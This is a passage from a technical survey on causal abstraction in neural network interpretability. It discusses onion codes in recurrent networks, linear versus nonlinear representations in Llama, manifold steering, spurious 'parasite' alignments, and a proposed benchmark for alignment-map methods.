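| Linear maps only | Rejects | Measured |
| Few parameters | Accepts, if the symbol reader is free | Counted |
| A shallow or gentle nonlinear map | Accepts short lists at best | Inferred from the toy |
| A linear reader or a small MLP | Rejects | Measured |
| A reader with the form of the network's own decoder | Accepts | Measured |
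| Success on new sequences | Probably accepts | Inferred |

By parameter count, the onion intervention is about as simple as a rotation at width 64 and much simpler at width 1,024. Its 30 symbol vectors and four scale vectors contain 2,176 numbers at width 64, where a rotation has 2,016 free parameters. At width 1,024 they contain 34,816, and a rotation has 523,776. These counts exclude the probe that reads the old symbol.

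Csordás and colleagues did not try reversible networks, but the toy gives an idea of what one would need. After a rotation and a rescaling, the coordinates are the sum $S$, which is always 1.75, and the difference $D$. One RevNet block can then compute

$$y_1 = S + \sigma_2(D), \qquad y_2 = D - 0.5\,(y_1 - 1.75) = \sigma_1 + 0.25\,\sigma_3.$$

The first coordinate holds only the second symbol, and the other holds the rest. Reading $\sigma_2$ from $D$ takes six rectified units, because the answer flips three times along the line. For position $j$ it flips $2^j - 1$ times, so reading position 9 in the same way would take about 1,000 units. A deeper map with spare neurons could extract one symbol per block, using two rectified units in each of nine blocks. The last position would therefore look extremely complex if complexity were measured by hidden size, but only moderately complex if it were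 measured by depth.

A limit on the map's steepness does worse. The closest states that differ in the second symbol are 0.5 apart in $D$ with three positions, but only 1/128 apart with nine positions and weights that keep halving. Any map that separates the symbols has to stretch those gaps, so a tight steepness limit would rule out this genuine code.

For the reader constraint, Csordás and colleagues measured how much of the sequence different probes could recover from the 64-neuron state. The percentages are the share of sequences recovered with every symbol right.

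| Probe | Network that receives its own outputs | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without its own outputs | 25% | 98% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |
| GRU with its own outputs | 98% | 100% |

The gates can read the code only one symbol at a time, and each symbol must be output and fed back in before they can read the next. The code would fail a test whose reader class stops at the next layer, or one whose reader class includes the whole recurrent decoder but not the feedback. Two rectified units were enough to read the earlier code with two signs, so a test's success on that code is little evidence that it will succeed on this one. However, the whole-sequence scores understate how well simple readers can recover the first symbol, which the network's own linear output layer reads directly.

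Nobody seems to have run the matching control, a probe with feedback on an untrained GRU, but it would be worth doing. If an untrained network's gates sit near one half, each step roughly halves what is already in the state, so the network stores its input at halving scales, with the newest symbol largest. A sufficiently strong probe might then read the sequence from a state that the network has not learned to use.

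Csordás and colleagues state that they evaluated the linear interventions on the GRU's validation set, but they do not say whether they also tested the onion intervention on new sequences. Memorisation is still very unlikely, because one formula with 2,176 numbers covers all of the roughly 20 trillion sequences of nine symbols. A stricter test would leave out one combination of symbol and position. For instance, training could exclude every case where the intervention puts a certain symbol in position 5, and the test could then consist of those cases. If the network uses an onion code, the intervention should succeed, because it learns the symbol's vector and the position's scale separately. A table with an entry for every symbol at every position would fail, because the entry for that combination would never have been trained.

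### Curved codes in pretrained language models

Onion codes may be found mainly in small recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues say that these codes suit a list read back in order but cannot serve as general storage. A lack of room favours them, because giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of nine positions would take nearly 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space. Large language models also keep very many features in a comparatively small state, so they might face the same constraint, but the study did not test any.

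*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but it mentions two cases that come close: the onion code and a GPT model trained on the board game Othello. The Othello model first seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, but later work found a linear representation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues refer instead to growing evidence that networks encode relevant information nonlinearly. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from "linear" having two meanings.

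Suppose a plane in a model's activations holds only the day of the week, encoded as an angle. The seven days form a circle, which no single direction can represent. The code is still linear, though multidimensional, because swapping both coordinates of the plane transfers the day perfectly. The average activations for seven days always fit in a flat six-dimensional subspace, whatever shape they make. The polar and onion codes are nonlinear because two variables share a subspace and no projection moves one without the other. A curved plot of one variable is therefore not enough to show that a code is nonlinear, since that also depends on what else the subspace holds.

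Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February, even though it arranges the months in a circle at the token that names the month and could plausibly find the answer by moving around it. Swapping in activations from the prompt "6+8=" made it answer February, and across the months this worked about as often as the model answers correctly by itself. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, eight-dimensional linear subspaces isolated the starting month and the number of months to add, with an IIA above 95%, but probes found no reliable circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

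Just after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points. This could be because the model has already combined the month with the number, and only the sum is needed from there on. That explanation is simpler than a nonlinear code, which an analyst who looked only at this point might suspect.

Manifold steering, which moves activations along curves, might look like better evidence for nonlinearity. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama's activations for each answer, such as each weekday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one day to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answers passed through the days in order on the curve but jumped between non-adjacent days on the line.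 They also added up how far the outputs strayed from the model's natural ones along each path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49.

But both paths have the same end points, and an interchange intervention uses only those. The curve is needed for the values in between. It also lies in a flat subspace because Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions before fitting it. They changed only the model's answers and left intermediate variables to future work, so the experiments don't show that any variable of an algorithm needs a nonlinear alignment map.

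They do propose constraining such maps by taking coordinates from curves fitted to natural activations. This should help against spurious matches, because the fit never uses the algorithm's outputs. For example, it would rule out the gender parasite. The average activations of masculine and feminine singular subjects differ only in gender, so moving from one to the other leaves the verb singular.

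The onion code is an example of a genuine code that could fail the test under this constraint. In the toy, sequences with the symbol a in position 2 have an average $D$ of 0.5. Decoding that average gives a in position 1 and b in position 2, which is the wrong symbol for position 2, so replacing the state with the average would fail. Fitting a separate curve for each setting of the other positions would avoid the error, but the analyst would have to know in advance which variables to hold fixed.

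Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama. They say these fall outside the linear representation hypothesis, meaning the version with one direction per concept. Their formal model treats an activation vector as a sum of points from several curved sets, one per concept, each inside its own flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions. If the subspaces are independent, a linear map can isolate every concept, however curved. They can't all be independent when $\sum_i k_i$ exceeds the number of neurons, and then no linear map can give each one its own coordinates. The onion code is an extreme case, where every term of the sum lies in the same subspace. Layers where the concepts' dimensions add up to more than the number of neurons are therefore a promising place to look for nonlinear causal variables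 in language models.

Other recent work makes a stronger case for curved representations but does not close this gap. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that purely linear representations of concepts are often inadequate for describing how a model's predictions change. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) shows that many attention heads jointly build a curved representation of the number of characters in a line. The model uses this curve to decide where to break the line, but the count could still occupy a subspace that it shares with no other variable.

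Success with a nonlinear map doesn't settle whether a code is nonlinear either, because a nonlinear map can also isolate a linear code. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports average IIAs between 70% and 95% for nonlinear maps on several causal variables in language models, but those scores alone don't show that the variables are encoded nonlinearly.

This work therefore does not refute the claim that no example is known. A convincing counterexample would have to meet three conditions. First, linear searches would have to fail at every useful intervention size, on a model where the same search can find other variables. Second, a nonlinear map would have to succeed on new inputs and fail on control networks. Third, the model would have to depend on the variable in ordinary runs. The carry in Llama met the first condition for rotations, but the map that then succeeded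 was a parasite.

### Simulated systems with known explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, took the known answers from outside machine learning. They assembled ten simulated systems with widely accepted high-level explanations, including a gas of particles that follows the ideal gas law, a transistor circuit that acts as logic gates, an old microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known sorting program. For each system they wrote the correct map by hand, then created invalid versions by breaking the system, the explanation or the map.

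They compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Measures based on interventions did best, but IIA detected only two of six failures designed to be subtle. Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. To compute it, they intervene on the explanation's variables, make matching changes in the system and average the disagreement between the two. They also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, and count any effect on the output as an error. Without that step, the measure missed two of the six failures.

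Disturbing the omitted parts would probably expose the gender parasite, because the verb depends on the subject's number, which the false algorithm leaves out. However, most alignment maps are meant to locate one variable among many that matter. Disturbing everything outside the left equality's coordinates, for example, would also destroy the right equality, so this step is fair only if the algorithm accounts for the rest of the layer.

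The study also estimates how many interventions a test needs. In the sorting transformer, the wrong explanation differed from the correct explanation on 1 in $\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$, and detecting the error reliably took about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions, or fewer than 40 at length 15. The number depends on how rare the error is, not on the network's size.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would not stop someone from building a map complex enough to pass. They also don't test for nonlinear codes of the onion kind. In their systems, each low-level variable belongs to at most one high-level variable, whereas both neurons in the toy network contribute to all three positions. Turning a voltage into a 0 or a 1 is nonlinear, but each wire still has its own meaning.

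### A benchmark with both kinds of case

A benchmark for alignment maps would test each method on networks whose correct maps are hidden from it. Each method would have to find a map and determine whether a given layer represents a given variable. The networks below would cover the main ways a method can fail.

| Network | Variable | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Toy onion model | Symbol at position 2 | Accept |
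| Small GRU with an onion code | Symbol at position 2 | Accept |
| Equality network scrambled by 1 to 12 reversible layers and unscrambled later | Left equality | Accept |
| Any of these with random weights | The same variable | Reject |
| Network trained to use And-Or | Variables of And-Or-And | Reject |
| Language model with an added, unused gender neuron | Gender as the cause of verb number | Reject |

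Across the scrambled networks, the code becomes gradually more complex, but whether the network uses it doesn't change. A method's acceptance rate at each depth would therefore show how much nonlinearity it tolerates. The analyst should first confirm by rotation that the unscrambled network stores the left equality, or train it to do so, as in the And-Or experiments.

The last row comes from a thought experiment by Sutter and colleagues. They copy an ordinary language model and add one neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The rest of the network doesn't use this neuron, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, but an alignment map can still join the neuron to the direction that controls the verb. One could build a second network by connecting the neuron to the verb, so that gender does control it. The two networks would have identical activations at that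 layer but opposite right answers, so any test based only on those activations would get one of them wrong. Storing gender in a polar or onion code in both networks would make the pair a test of nonlinear maps as well.

Each method should receive the same search budget on every network and fix its thresholds on a separate set. The benchmark should report both the share of genuine codes each method accepts and the share of spurious matches it rejects. Averaging the two would give 50% to a method that rejects everything, hiding the failure the benchmark is meant to expose.

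A method that makes no mistakes on 20 independent genuine codes could still have a true error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes about 60 networks, and doing the same for spurious matches takes about 60 more. Retraining one small GRU from 60 random seeds would take little compute, but the results would apply only to onion codes, so the 60 networks should include several kinds of code.
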